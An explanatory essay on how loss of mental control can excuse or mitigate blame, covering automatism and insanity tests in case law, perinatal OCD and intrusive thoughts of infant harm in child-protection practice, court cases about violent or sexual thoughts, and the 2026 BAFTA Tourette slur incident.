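# Impaired mental control as an excuse in law and ethics

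## How a lack of mental control can excuse

Law and everyday morality sometimes blame a person less, or not at all, because he could not control his own mind. Suppose three men are each standing beside a stranger on a railway platform. The first loses his temper and shoves the stranger. The second has an epileptic seizure, and his jerking arm knocks the stranger down. The third only imagines shoving the stranger. The first two may cause the same bruise, but only the first is clearly to blame.

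A man who shoves a stranger on a train platform has a *justification* if the stranger was about to push a child onto the track, because the shove was then the right thing to do. An *excuse* is a ground for not blaming, or blaming less, an otherwise accountable agent who did something wrong. H2O's *Insanity*, a chapter of an open law casebook, classes the insanity defence as an excuse, since acquitting a killer does not mean that the killing was right, only that the killer does not answer for it. An *exemption* is a ground for not treating someone or something as an accountable agent at all, or for now. Toddlers and patients in delirium are exempt. *Mitigation* reduces blame or punishment without removing responsibility.

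An excuse can fail because of *prior fault*, which is blame for an earlier choice that led to the loss of control. Suppose the man with epilepsy had hit the stranger with his car during a seizure, after his doctor had told him to stop driving. He still could not have controlled the seizure, but he could have chosen not to drive.

Blame ordinarily requires both knowledge and control. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what he was doing and that it was wrong. He must also have been able to control what he did, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. A person can lose control over four different things: which thoughts arise, what he attends to, which impulses he acts on, and whether he is aware of acting at all. He can lose control over one of these without losing it over the others. For example, someone troubled by a violent image forty times a day may have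 full control of his hands, while a sleepwalker can unlock a door and start a car without knowing it.

### The act and the intention

A criminal charge is decided in several stages, and a failure of control can count at any of them. The prosecution must first show conduct (the *actus reus*) and, for most serious crimes, a mental element (the *mens rea*) such as intention or recklessness. The conduct must be voluntary. Bastani and Gavaghan (2016), in *Challenges to "A Most Dangerous Doctrine" or a "Fantastic Theory"*, trace the voluntariness requirement in New Zealand to *Kilbride v Lake* (1962), where the judge held that nobody is criminally responsible for an act unless "some other course" was open to him.

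Lawyers call the plea that conduct was involuntary *automatism*. Lord Denning's often-quoted definition covers movement "by the muscles without any control by the mind", as in a spasm or convulsion, and also what a person does while unconscious of doing it, as in concussion or sleepwalking. English courts require a complete destruction of voluntary control, so partial control defeats the plea. In *Broome v Perkins* (1987) a diabetic man with low blood sugar drove five miles home, badly, but he braked behind a queue of traffic and steered away from another vehicle. The court took those reactions as proof that he still had some control. In the Canadian case *R v Parks* (1992) a sleepwalker drove through seven sets of traffic lights to the house of his wife's parents and killed his mother-in-law, and his plea succeeded. The two results conflict if the test is control of the limbs, but they fit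 together better if Parks's plea succeeded because he was asleep.

Reacting quickly does not make an act involuntary either. In *M v R* (2013), which Bastani and Gavaghan also discuss, a New Zealand father said that he had slapped his daughter "instinctively". The Court of Appeal held that instinct involves no loss of physical control or clouding of consciousness, so the slap was still his act, though instinct may bear on whether he intended it.

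English law treats automatism differently depending on its cause. If the cause is external, such as a blow to the head, the result is a plain acquittal, and once there is proper evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the cause is internal, the courts treat the case as one of insanity, which the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities. Epilepsy counts as internal, as does high blood sugar in a diabetic who has not taken insulin. Low blood sugar in a diabetic who has taken insulin but not eaten counts as external, so two people with the same illness can do the same thing in a similar daze and receive different verdicts.

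Courts often consider prior fault at this stage. They have rejected the plea from a motorist who nodded off, since he could have stopped the car once he felt sleepy. They have also refused it to a man who drove while sleepwalking after drinking, because he knew from earlier episodes that alcohol had this effect on him.

A person may also be excused because he lacked the mental element of the offence. A man who squeezes someone's neck under the delusion that it is a lemon does not intend to hurt anyone. A lapse of attention often has the same effect. Someone who absent-mindedly walks out of a shop with an unpaid item has not stolen it, because theft requires dishonesty. But where the offence consists in carelessness, as with much bad driving, the lapse may be what the prosecution has to prove.

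### Insanity

Neither of these excuses covers people who know what they are doing, intend it and control their movements, but say that mental illness left them unable to stop. Whether they have a defence depends on how the jurisdiction defines insanity.

The older definition dates from 1843. After a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of killing the prime minister's secretary on the ground of insanity, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. The modern alternative is section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Both definitions require mental illness, but they differ in what else they require. A *cognitive test* concerns whether the defendant could know what he was doing or that it was wrong. A *control test*, also called the volitional test, concerns whether he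 could keep his conduct within the law.

| Rule | Its words | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten (1843) | "labouring under such a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" | the cause |
| | "as not to know the nature and quality of the act he was doing" | cognitive: what the act was |
| | or, if he knew that, "he did not know he was doing what was wrong" | cognitive: that it was wrong |
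| Model Penal Code 4.01 (1962) | "as a result of mental disease or defect he lacks substantial capacity" | the cause, and how severe the loss must be |
| | "either to appreciate the criminality [wrongfulness] of his conduct" | cognitive |
| | "or to conform his conduct to the requirements of law" | control |

*Commonwealth v. McHoul* (1967), a Massachusetts case, depended on the difference between knowing that an act is wrong and being able to control it. McHoul, a patient at Boston State Hospital, broke into a house and assaulted a woman. Within half an hour he told a nurse that he had done "something wrong", so he knew it was wrong. The trial judge instructed the jury that an irresistible impulse was no defence unless the defendant also failed to understand the act and its wrongness. Justice Whittemore, writing for the state's highest court, held that this instruction was an error and ordered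 the verdicts set aside. He held that in Massachusetts a loss of control could excuse by itself, and that judges should in future instruct juries in the words of section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code.

Whittemore's opinion also explains why the drafters of the Code avoided the phrase "irresistible impulse". The phrase suggests something sudden, but a person may brood for days over an act that illness drives him to. An older Massachusetts judgment had described such an act as an involuntary movement of the body, not directed by the mind. Whittemore thought this no longer matched how people understood human action, because the mind may well take part in planning a compulsive act. The control test therefore differs from automatism. A defendant who relies on the control test admits that he acted but says that he could not have held back.

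The meaning of each word in the cognitive part is disputed. *Definitions of "Insanity"*, a chapter from an American criminal law text, distinguishes a thin sense of "know", which requires only that the defendant can say "I was strangling her", from a deeper sense, which requires him to grasp what the act meant for its victim. "Appreciate" tends to suggest the deeper sense. "Wrong" may mean illegal or immoral, and the choice matters for someone who believes that God has ordered a killing he knows is illegal.

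England and New Zealand still use the M'Naghten rules. In *R v Kopsch* (1925) the Lord Chief Justice called uncontrollable impulse a "fantastic theory" that would be "merely subversive" if it became law. Bastani and Gavaghan, who want New Zealand to adopt a control test, list the jurisdictions that accept one, including Ireland, South Africa, Germany and every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria and New South Wales. Opponents mainly worry that nobody may be able to tell an impulse that a person could not resist from one that he did not resist.

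### Short of acquittal

Under the M'Naghten rules, a failure of control does not establish insanity in English law, but a defendant charged with murder can use much the same evidence to plead *diminished responsibility*. He must show an abnormality of mental functioning that arose from a recognised medical condition and helps to explain the killing. The abnormality must have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgment or exercise self-control. If he succeeds, he is convicted of manslaughter instead of murder, and the judge no longer has to impose a life sentence.

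Finally, a judge can take account of an impairment at sentencing even if it is too slight, or of the wrong kind, to support any defence. At both of these stages the law mitigates, but the defendant remains responsible.

### The United States today

Until the early 1980s, American law was moving towards section 4.01. Then John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, was acquitted by reason of insanity, and public anger led many legislatures to move away from it. Congress enacted a federal test close to M'Naghten, with no control part. *Definitions of "Insanity"* counts 27 states and the federal government as applying M'Naghten or something narrower. Bastani and Gavaghan cite a 2014 count of 17 states with a control test.

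A handful of states have gone further. Since 1995 Kansas has let a defendant use mental illness only to show that he lacked the intention, or other mental state, that the offence requires. James Kahler was tried under that rule after he shot dead his estranged wife, their two daughters and his wife's grandmother in 2009. Howe's *Opinion analysis*, a report on the Supreme Court's decision in the case, reports that a defence expert testified that Kahler had been so depressed that he could not help himself. That testimony concerned control, but in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) the Court considered a question about knowledge, whether the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a state to acquit a defendant who could not tell right from wrong because of mental illness.

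In Kahler v. Kansas, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Constitution does not require states to excuse defendants whose mental illness kept them from recognizing that their acts were morally wrong. Justice Kagan reasoned that a state's rule of criminal responsibility is unconstitutional only if it violates a principle so entrenched that no state may depart from it, and that definitions of insanity have always varied too much to meet that standard. She added that Kansas considers evidence of mental illness both in deciding intent and at sentencing. KCUR, the public radio station in Kansas City, quoted her warning that a ruling for Kahler would also strike down the laws of 16 other states, where the insanity test depends on whether the defendant knew the act was illegal, regardless of whether he knew it was immoral.

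Justice Breyer, in dissent, imagined two defendants who have each shot a man. Because of mental illness, one believed the man was a dog, and the other believed a dog had told him to shoot. Traditional law acquits both, but Kansas can convict the second because he intended to kill a person. *Due Process Clause Does Not Require States to Adopt the M'Naughten* (2020), a commentary in a journal of forensic psychiatry, strengthens the example by observing that almost no psychotic patient mistakes a man for a dog, while hallucinated commands and delusions that make violence seem right are familiar to clinicians. If so, the Kansas rule excuses a delusion that hardly anyone has. And if the Constitution does not require states to excuse someone who could not tell right from wrong, it is hard to see how it could require them to excuse someone who knew the act was wrong but could not stop himself.

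Howe counts five states that have abolished the traditional defence. WKYU's *GOP lawmakers push to end insanity defense for crimes in Kentucky* (2026) lists four, Idaho, Utah, Montana and Kansas; the fifth is Alaska, which keeps a defence for people who did not know the nature of their act. In January 2026, Kentucky legislators filed a bill that would have ended the defence there. A Kentucky jury had found Ronald Exantus not guilty by reason of insanity of killing a six-year-old boy, Logan Tipton, but "guilty but mentally ill" of assaulting the boy's family in the same attack. He left prison after less than half of a 20-year sentence. The state's House of Representatives passed a milder version of the bill. Under that version, as its sponsor explained in LEX 18's *After receiving strong bipartisan support, 'Logan's Law' passes through Kentucky House*, a defendant must be sane on all charges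 from one course of conduct or insane on all of them. The governor has since signed the bill, which revises the mental illness standards in criminal cases, according to LEX 18's *Gov. Andy Beshear signs Logan's Law to strengthen Kentucky sentencing and parole*.

The all-or-nothing rule covers the whole episode, which moves insanity some way from an excuse towards an exemption. Under M'Naghten, a jury considers the particular act, so a person can be insane as to one blow and responsible for the next. Florida's attorney general wants the state to adopt a test of criminal intent alone, as Kansas has. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida AG Uthmeier says insanity defense must be reformed* reports that his proposal would also prevent courts from reducing a sentence below the statutory minimum because a defendant needs treatment.

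Massachusetts still has the broad test. When Lindsay Clancy stood trial there in 2026 for the murder of her three children, Becker (2026), in *Insanity defenses rarely work. Lindsay Clancy's case may be different*, pointed to state law as a reason she might succeed where most defendants fail. *McHoul* shows two features of that law that help defendants: the control part of the test, and the rule that the prosecution must prove the defendant responsible. The trial ended in a mistrial, with a single juror holding out. Levenson (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the 'insanity defense'*, connected the holdout with a lasting distrust of the defence. The wording of the test may matter less than lawyers suppose, since *Definitions of "Insanity"* cites research in which jurors ignored or misunderstood the legal test and went by their own sense of who deserves punishment.

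### Thoughts alone

The man who only imagined the shove has committed no crime under any of these rules, because there was no conduct. This cannot be explained entirely by the common view that thoughts lie outside our control, since a man who deliberately spends an hour planning a murder in his head also commits no crime. Other reasons for the rule are that an imagined act injures nobody and is a poor sign of what someone will do, since people imagine many things they would never carry out. Punishing people at that point would also remove their reason to change their minds. And the state could hardly prove a bare thought without prying into minds or extracting confessions. Intention starts to matter once outward conduct accompanies it, such as an agreement in conspiracy or a real step towards the crime in an attempt.

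Moral judgment also extends to thoughts. Friends may think worse of a man who enjoys a fantasy and dwells on it, but not of one who had the same thought involuntarily and was horrified by it.

Civil law deals separately with whether a person had the capacity to make a particular decision, such as refusing an operation or signing a contract. This question can arise even when nobody has done anything wrong, and the answer determines whether the decision stands, not whether anyone deserves blame.

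## Unwanted thoughts of harming one's baby

Criminal courts do not punish people for thoughts alone, but a parent can lose contact with her child because of a thought. Child protection agencies are meant to act before harm happens, so they treat what a parent says about her thoughts as evidence. Some of the parents they investigate have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

An *intrusive thought* is an unwanted thought, image or urge that comes to mind involuntarily. It becomes an *obsession* when it keeps returning and causes marked distress. A *compulsion* is a repeated act that a person feels driven to perform, often to relieve that distress. Compulsions can be outward, like washing, or mental, like counting silently until a bad picture goes away. Obsessions are typically *ego-dystonic*, meaning that they feel contrary to the person's own values or wishes. The Royal College of Psychiatrists'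 *Perinatal OCD* (2021), a guide for patients, estimates that 2 to 3 in every 100 women have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) in the year after giving birth.

### A disclosure taken for a threat

Anna is a composite drawn from published accounts. Her son is six weeks old. Several times a day, usually while she is changing him, she sees herself throwing him down the stairs. She loves him and has never hurt anyone. She has hidden the kitchen knives, she will not bathe him unless her husband is at home, and she repeats a prayer under her breath until the picture fades. When she tells a clinician that she keeps picturing herself hurting the baby and is terrified that she will do it, the clinician reports her to child protection.

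Anna has told the clinician that she thinks about harming her child, and people who plan violence do think about it beforehand. To the clinician, her terror then sounds like a prediction based on something only she knows about herself. Hiding the knives seems to confirm it, since a safe mother would have no reason to hide them. When Anna asks again whether she might be dangerous, and confesses two more images, the clinician takes this as a sign that the danger is growing.

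These are all ordinary symptoms of OCD. Gupta and Kiran (2018) explain in *Obsessive–compulsive disorder and child safeguarding* that such patients are usually afraid of acting on the thoughts and take precautions against it, such as removing sharp objects from the house. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion.

In *A hidden problem*, Challacombe and Wroe (2013) describe two women who met with this response. Professionals missed the OCD, classed both women as "at high risk" of harming their children and admitted them to specialist mother and baby units. Staff severely restricted their contact with their babies, and the authorities began child protection proceedings. The women's OCD became much worse because the professionals seemed to confirm their existing fear that their thoughts made them dangerous. Both did well with cognitive behavioural therapy after they left hospital.

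We cannot tell how often this happens from two patients known to their own therapists. But Nichole Fairbrother, a psychologist who studies these thoughts in new mothers, told Medical Xpress (2022) that she also knew of people with postpartum OCD who had had a child removed. In *Health practitioners’ recognition and management of postpartum obsessive-compulsive thoughts of infant harm*, Mulcahy, Rees and colleagues gave 94 practitioners who work with new mothers a written case of this kind. Almost 70 per cent failed to recognise the obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and most chose at least one response likely to aggravate them.

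The clinician does have reason to worry, because one or two mothers in a thousand develop postpartum psychosis, which can bring delusions and hallucinations within hours and can threaten life. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* therefore recommends that clinicians assess thoughts of harm fully before they refer anyone to child protection. According to the guideline, such thoughts are usually dangerous only alongside psychosis or suicidality, and a mother who is distressed by them and has no wish to act poses a low risk. A mother who says she intends to hurt the baby, or who seems untroubled by the idea, needs a different response. Anna's clinician could have learned most of this by asking her what the pictures feel like and what she does when one comes.

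OCD can harm a child in other ways. In *Risk assessment and management in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Veale, Freeston and colleagues (2009) distinguish the apparent "primary" risk, that a patient will do what she imagines, from less obvious "secondary" risks that deserve more careful thought. Gupta and Kiran mention a mother so afraid of infection that she kept her six-year-old son out of school, stopped him playing with other children and bathed him three times a day. They think an assessment of the boy's welfare would be appropriate. The reason for one is how his mother treats him, regardless of what she imagines.

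### How common the thoughts are, and how dangerous

Intrusive thoughts are close to universal. Radomsky, Alcolado, Abramowitz and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 university students at 15 sites in 13 countries, and 93.6 per cent reported at least one intrusion in the previous three months. But that figure includes doubts, such as whether one locked the door, which were the most common kind. Repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, were the least common. Radomsky told HuffPost (2014) that most people who think of jumping off a metro platform dismiss the thought as strange or silly, while a person with OCD may worry that it means he is suicidal. People with OCD have such thoughts more often and find them more upsetting, but the content seems to be the same.

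About half of new mothers report unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby on purpose, and nearly all have thoughts of an accident. The best evidence on whether thoughts of intentional harm predict violence comes from a cohort of 763 women in British Columbia. *Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Fairbrother, Collardeau and colleagues, 2022) reports on 388 of these women, who completed questionnaires and interviews after the birth. Of the mothers who had thoughts of intentional harm, 2.6 per cent reported physical aggression towards the baby, compared with 3.1 per cent of those who did not. Among mothers with OCD, the figure was 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent among those without it.

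The percentages are based on very few people. Beck, Sachet and colleagues (2026), in *Unwanted Intrusive Thoughts of Infant-Related Sexual Harm*, report the counts behind the main comparison as four mothers with the thoughts and six without. With numbers that small, the study could have missed a true doubling or halving of the risk. But it makes it unlikely that mothers like Anna are many times more dangerous than others, which is roughly what a clinician assumes when treating the thought as a plan.

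Beck and colleagues asked the same question about sexual thoughts, using the same cohort. Interviewers first explained that unwanted thoughts are normal and gave examples of their own. Of 414 parents, 38 (9.2 per cent) reported at least one unwanted thought of sexual harm to the baby. Earlier studies that offered similar reassurance and a list of possible thoughts found rates above 8 per cent, and studies without them found rates below 5 per cent, so parents probably conceal many such thoughts unless someone makes it safe to admit them. The researchers collected the answers about behaviour anonymously, and the provincial child protection ministry accepted that they therefore could not report abuse. Of the 330 parents who answered both sets of questions, one reported touching the baby sexually, and that parent had reported no such thoughts. One case cannot establish that the thoughts are harmless,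 and Beck and colleagues call for a larger study. Their sample was also fairly wealthy and well educated, and many participants dropped out.

Clinicians often put the point more strongly. The Royal College of Psychiatrists tells patients that there are no recorded cases of people with OCD acting on their obsessional thoughts. Gupta and Kiran suggest that the risk is probably well below that of the general population, and compare it with the risk that someone afraid of heights will fall from a tall building. These claims may well be true, but the absence of recorded cases is partly due to how obsessions are defined. If a mother did what she had pictured, her doctors would probably conclude that the thought had not been an obsession. The Canadian cohort is better evidence because the researchers asked about thoughts and behaviour separately.

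### Why trying not to think it fails

Anna tries to push the picture away. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published an experiment on what happens when people do this. Students sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder for five minutes. Wegner's team told one group not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of one. On average they did so more than once a minute. For the next five minutes the same students were free to think of a white bear, and they thought of it more often than a second group who had been told to think of it from the start. Psychologists call this later increase the *rebound effect*.

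In a second experiment, Wegner's team told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and these students had a smaller rebound. Wegner first proposed that people suppressing a thought distract themselves with whatever is around them, and those things later remind them of the thought. He later added that part of the mind must keep checking whether the thought has returned, which keeps it easy to recall. When a person is tired or busy, the effortful search for distractions weakens while the checking continues.

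Later studies partly support this. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street pooled 28 controlled studies in 2001 and found a small to moderate rebound after suppression, but no sign that people think of the forbidden thing more often while suppressing it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis pooled 31 studies in 2020 and also found the rebound, along with an increase during suppression, but only in people doing another demanding mental task at the same time. A sleep-deprived mother of a newborn is probably in that position for much of the day.

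In 2012 Magee, Harden and Teachman reviewed experiments on thought suppression that compared people with and without psychological disorders. They found no overall difference in how often the thought came back, and people with obsessive-compulsive symptoms did slightly better than others while they were suppressing it. A few minutes in a laboratory may be a poor model of months with a frightening image, but the result bears on whether people with OCD have *impaired* control. Hardly anyone can keep a thought from arising by willing it away, and Anna seems about as able to do so as her clinician. She differs in how often the thought comes, how much it frightens her and what she does about it.

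Treatment follows the same reasoning. The therapist teaches Anna to let the picture come, rather than to suppress it more effectively. She practices changing and bathing the baby without the prayer and without her husband in the next room, until she finds that nothing happens. Separating her from her son has the opposite effect because it removes her chances to find this out.

### Blaming oneself for a thought

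Anna thinks the picture in her head makes her a monster, though she would not think badly of her sister for having the same one. Psychologists trace this to two habits of thought. Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman called the first *thought-action fusion* and published a questionnaire to measure it in 1996. In its moral form, a person believes that thinking of something terrible is nearly as bad as doing it. In its likelihood form, she believes that thinking of it makes it more likely to happen.

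The other habit is *inflated responsibility*, which the psychologist Paul Salkovskis made central to his account of OCD in the 1980s. The person believes she has a pivotal power to cause or prevent some disaster, and that failing to prevent it is as bad as causing it. Once Anna has thought of the stairs, she feels warned, and believes that if she carries the baby past them without taking precautions and he is hurt, it will be her fault. So she prays, avoids the stairs and asks her husband to carry him. When the baby comes to no harm, she credits the precautions, and the next picture seems just as urgent.

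A Dutch experiment from 1999 suggests that such beliefs can produce intrusions as well as result from them. Rassin and colleagues connected 45 volunteers to a machine that they claimed could detect the thought "apple". They told 19 of the volunteers that thinking of an apple might give another person an electric shock. Those 19, who had no disorder, reported more thoughts of apples than the rest, more discomfort and more effort to avoid the thoughts.

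*Consensus recommendations for the assessment and treatment of perinatal obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD)*, which reports the agreement of an expert panel, recommends teaching parents that ordinary intrusions can turn into OCD when a parent fears that they show her true values or will make her act against them. A clinician who reports Anna only because she pictured harming her baby accepts the belief that having such a thought makes the act more likely, and in effect tells her that she was right to fear it.

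Strictly speaking, Anna needs no excuse, because she has done nothing wrong. A frightened clinician mostly needs to know that having the picture reveals very little about what Anna wants, because she lacks control over it.

### Two court cases about thoughts

American appeals courts have twice had to decide what the state may do about thoughts that the person having them had not rejected so clearly. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), a man with a long record of sexual offences, including offences against children, began having sexual thoughts about children while driving home from work. He drove to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, watched several youths for 15 to 30 minutes, thought about sexual contact with them, and left without approaching them. He told his psychologist and his self-help group. An anonymous informant told his former probation officer, the police found out, and the city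 permanently banned him from all its parks.

Doe argued that the city was punishing him for his thoughts, which the First Amendment protects. A panel of three judges agreed with him, but the full Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reheard the case and ruled for the city by eight votes to three. Judge Ripple, writing for the majority, reasoned that the city had banned Doe because his urges had led him to go where children were and he had brought himself to the brink of an offence, not merely because he had a fantasy. The majority also held that Doe had no fundamental right to use the parks, so the city needed only a rational reason to exclude him. Judge Williams, in dissent, replied that Doe had only stood in a public park and left. Nobody would have objected to that without knowing his thoughts, so in her view the ban punished him for thinking.

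The dissent is right that his thoughts turned an innocent visit into a threat. But thoughts often give conduct its meaning, and the majority could also point to his record and to the fact that he had gone towards the children. Anna has no record and avoids being alone with her son, so even on the majority's reasoning, very little in her conduct would justify keeping them apart. In both cases, the authorities learned of the thoughts because the person had asked for help. Other people in treatment may hide similar thoughts as a result.

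*United States v. Valle* (2015) concerned a New York police officer, Gilberto Valle, who used a fetish website to discuss kidnapping, torturing, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found the messages and went to the FBI. Valle had exchanged such messages with 24 people, and prosecutors accepted that his conversations with 21 of them were fantasy. They charged him with conspiracy to kidnap based on the other three. Conspiracy requires a real agreement and a real intention to carry it out. A jury convicted him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence.

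The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that acquittal by two votes to one. Judge Parker found that the supposedly real conversations were much like the admitted fantasies. Dates that Valle had agreed for kidnappings passed without anyone mentioning them, and he had claimed to have equipment he did not own. Parker wrote that fantasising about a crime, "even a crime of violence against a real person whom you know", is not a crime. Judge Straub dissented. Valle had searched online for ways to subdue a victim, looked up information about some of the women and visited one of them, and Straub thought a reasonable jury could infer a real plan from this. The judges disagreed mainly about who should weigh the evidence, and none of them thought the fantasy alone would have been enough to convict.

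Neither court asked whether the man could have stopped thinking as he did. Valle could presumably have closed his laptop, but his acquittal did not depend on whether he could.

### Dwelling on a thought

Moral judgment can be stricter than the law towards someone who dwells on a thought, but the time he spends on it is a poor guide to blame. Anna may spend three hours a day on hers, checking that she felt no pleasure in the latest picture. She does this deliberately, at least some of the time, because she wants to be certain that her child is safe with her. A crime novelist may dwell on a murder for a year. Valle is open to blame because he went back to the thought to enjoy imagining that real women suffered, when he could have turned to something else. Wegner's red Volkswagen experiment is some evidence that people have some choice about where to direct their attention next, even if they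 can't stop a thought from returning.

People disagree about how much this matters. In 2001 Cohen and Rozin asked American Jews and Protestants to judge characters who had bad thoughts, such as a man who thinks about having an affair. The two groups judged the corresponding acts alike, but the Protestants judged the thinkers more harshly, partly because they were more inclined to believe that people can control such thoughts and that the thoughts lead to action. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, but some of it would remain even if the facts were settled, since some philosophers hold that people can be responsible for attitudes they do not control.

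The belief that dwelling on violent thoughts leads to violence is hard to test. *Misclassifying Ego-Syntonic Violence as Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2026), a forensic psychiatry article, draws on research in which violent offenders used fantasy to rehearse crimes, feel powerful or steady their moods. Such fantasies are *ego-syntonic*, meaning they fit what the person wants. But studies of offenders leave out people who had the same fantasies and never offended, so they cannot show how dangerous the fantasies are.

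The article mainly warns that courts may mistake these fantasies for obsessions. The standard American diagnostic manual describes obsessions as intrusive, unwanted and usually distressing, without expressly requiring that they be ego-dystonic. A man can call a fantasy unwanted because it might send him to prison. Chicago police arrested William Heirens in the 1940s, when he was 17, and charged him with three murders and more than 100 burglaries. He told psychiatrists that he had drawn and burned about 500 plans for getting into buildings. One night he resisted for two hours, sweating, before he went out and burgled. On a checklist this looks like OCD. But the psychiatrists' report contained no sign of guilt or moral conflict over the crimes, and the article concludes that he was struggling with tension and the fear of consequences. His account is weak evidence either way, because he later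 withdrew his confession.

A diagnosis of OCD can affect a criminal sentence. In the Australian case *R v. Grehan*, a man had collected more than 44,000 images of child exploitation. A psychologist attributed the collecting to chronic OCD, and the Queensland Court of Appeal reduced his sentence partly for that reason. *Misclassifying Ego-Syntonic Violence as Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* disputes the diagnosis, because Grehan paid for the images, masturbated to them and began collecting again soon after erasing his files. The article accepts that genuine OCD may sometimes be a mitigating factor when distress has badly affected a person's judgment. It seldom amounts to insanity under a cognitive test, because most patients know that their fears are excessive, and even the roughly 4 per cent who are convinced their fears are true still know right from wrong.

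People with either condition call their thoughts "unwanted", so an expert cannot rely on that word to tell the two apart. Conduct is better evidence. People with harm obsessions tend to avoid the children, knives and situations that trigger the thoughts, whereas Grehan paid for more.

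## The slur shouted at the 2026 BAFTA ceremony

People with harm obsessions dread doing something terrible but typically don't do it, whereas some people with Tourette syndrome do say terrible things aloud. Tourette syndrome is a neurological condition that begins in childhood and causes *tics*, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. Many tics are as slight as a blink or a sniff. *Coprolalia*, the tic of uttering obscene or socially forbidden words, affects about one in ten people with the syndrome and up to three in ten of those who attend specialist clinics.

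John Davidson, a Scottish campaigner with severe Tourette syndrome, has this kind of tic. On 22 February 2026 he shouted a racial slur at the British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) film awards while two Black actors were on stage. In the public argument that followed, people did not separate the questions of whether he was to blame, whether anyone was harmed, and who owed an apology or should have taken precautions.

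### The ceremony and the broadcast

Davidson was at the Royal Festival Hall in London because of *I Swear*, a film about his life. Before the ceremony, the floor manager told the audience that they might hear involuntary sounds. Mint's *‘Tourette’s syndrome is a disability’* reports that Davidson shouted during the opening speech by BAFTA's chair and again while the makers of a children's film accepted their prize.

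Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, two stars of the film *Sinners*, were presenting the award for visual effects when Davidson shouted the slur. They looked up and carried on. The host, Alan Cumming, then told the audience that the tics were involuntary and apologised to anyone offended. According to rova's *John Davidson intends to apologise directly to Michael B Jordan*, Davidson was sitting 40 rows back and had assumed nobody on stage could hear him until he saw the two men look up. He left the hall soon afterwards and watched the rest on a screen.

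The BBC showed the ceremony about two hours later. *BAFTA and BBC apologize for broadcasting racial slur during awards show* (Lawless, 2026) reports that viewers could hear the slur and that it was still on the BBC's streaming service the next morning. The BBC apologised, and its complaints unit ruled in April that the broadcast had breached editorial standards, though not intentionally. STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026) gives the unit's reasons for believing the production team, who said they had not heard or recognised the word. It was very indistinct on the recording. When Davidson shouted it again about ten minutes later, the team recognised it and cut it at once, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had been content to broadcast the first. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026)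 adds that the second tic was directed at another *Sinners* actor, Wunmi Mosaku. The unit was more critical of how the streaming service was handled. Staff were unsure whether the word was audible and did not decide to take the recording down until about 9.30 the next morning, which the unit called "a serious mistake".

### Whether Davidson was to blame

Some viewers thought the slur had exposed Davidson's real beliefs, an accusation that BBC Science Focus' *What Tourette's really tells us about intrusive thoughts* (2026) describes as frequent in the days that followed. Their one piece of evidence was how well the word fit the occasion. He had shouted a slur against Black people when two Black men were in front of him, which made it look as though he meant it.

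But coprolalia depends on the social setting. The Tourette Association of America's *TAA Statement on the 2026 BAFTA Awards* (2026) explains that people with the tic often report saying "the worst thing at the worst time". A person only needs to know what would be worst to have such a tic. We would therefore expect the same timing from a racist and from a man with coprolalia who hates racism, so we can't tell from the timing which of them Davidson is. An interview he gave the year before is slightly better evidence, because he had no scandal to explain away at the time. The Tab's *John Davidson reveals why his Tourette’s makes him say racial slurs* quotes him as saying that this slur is one of his frequent tics, that he hates racists, and that people misunderstand him.

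Prior fault is harder to dismiss. Davidson knew that he would probably tic and that he might shout this word, much as a driver with epilepsy knows that he may have a seizure. But the driver could take the bus, and other people on the road have no say in the risk he takes. BAFTA knew about Davidson's tics, invited him and warned the audience. Davidson could have avoided the risk only by missing a celebration of the film about his own life, and someone with frequent tics who always avoided that risk would seldom leave the house. He also had some assurance about the broadcast, since RTÉ quotes him as saying that BAFTA had told guests any swearing would be edited out. He has questioned why there was a microphone just in front of his seat. Perhaps he should have asked about microphones, or for a separate room from the start, but the organisers were better placed to think of both.

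### Harm, apologies and precautions

Davidson could have hurt people without being to blame. A slur hurts partly because of what the speaker means by it, and learning that he meant nothing by it may remove that part. It still hurts because of the word's history, and because the presenters heard it in front of a full hall and had to go on. The Tourette Association of America, whose members have good reason to play this down, began its statement by saying that the hurt "cannot be minimized". REVOLT (2026) reports that Lindo wished someone from BAFTA had spoken to him and Jordan afterwards.

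Randall (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, accepts that the tic was involuntary but argues that an apology was owed anyway. Randall is an emeritus professor of law who uses a mobility cart. When she accidentally runs into someone, she says she is sorry and asks whether they are hurt, rather than telling them that she is disabled and didn't mean it. Such an apology admits no fault, but it tells the injured person that their injury matters to the person who caused it. Someone who leaves it out because they have a good excuse is answering an accusation that the injured person may never have made. Randall criticizes Cumming for explaining the cause of the outburst without addressing the two men subjected to it.

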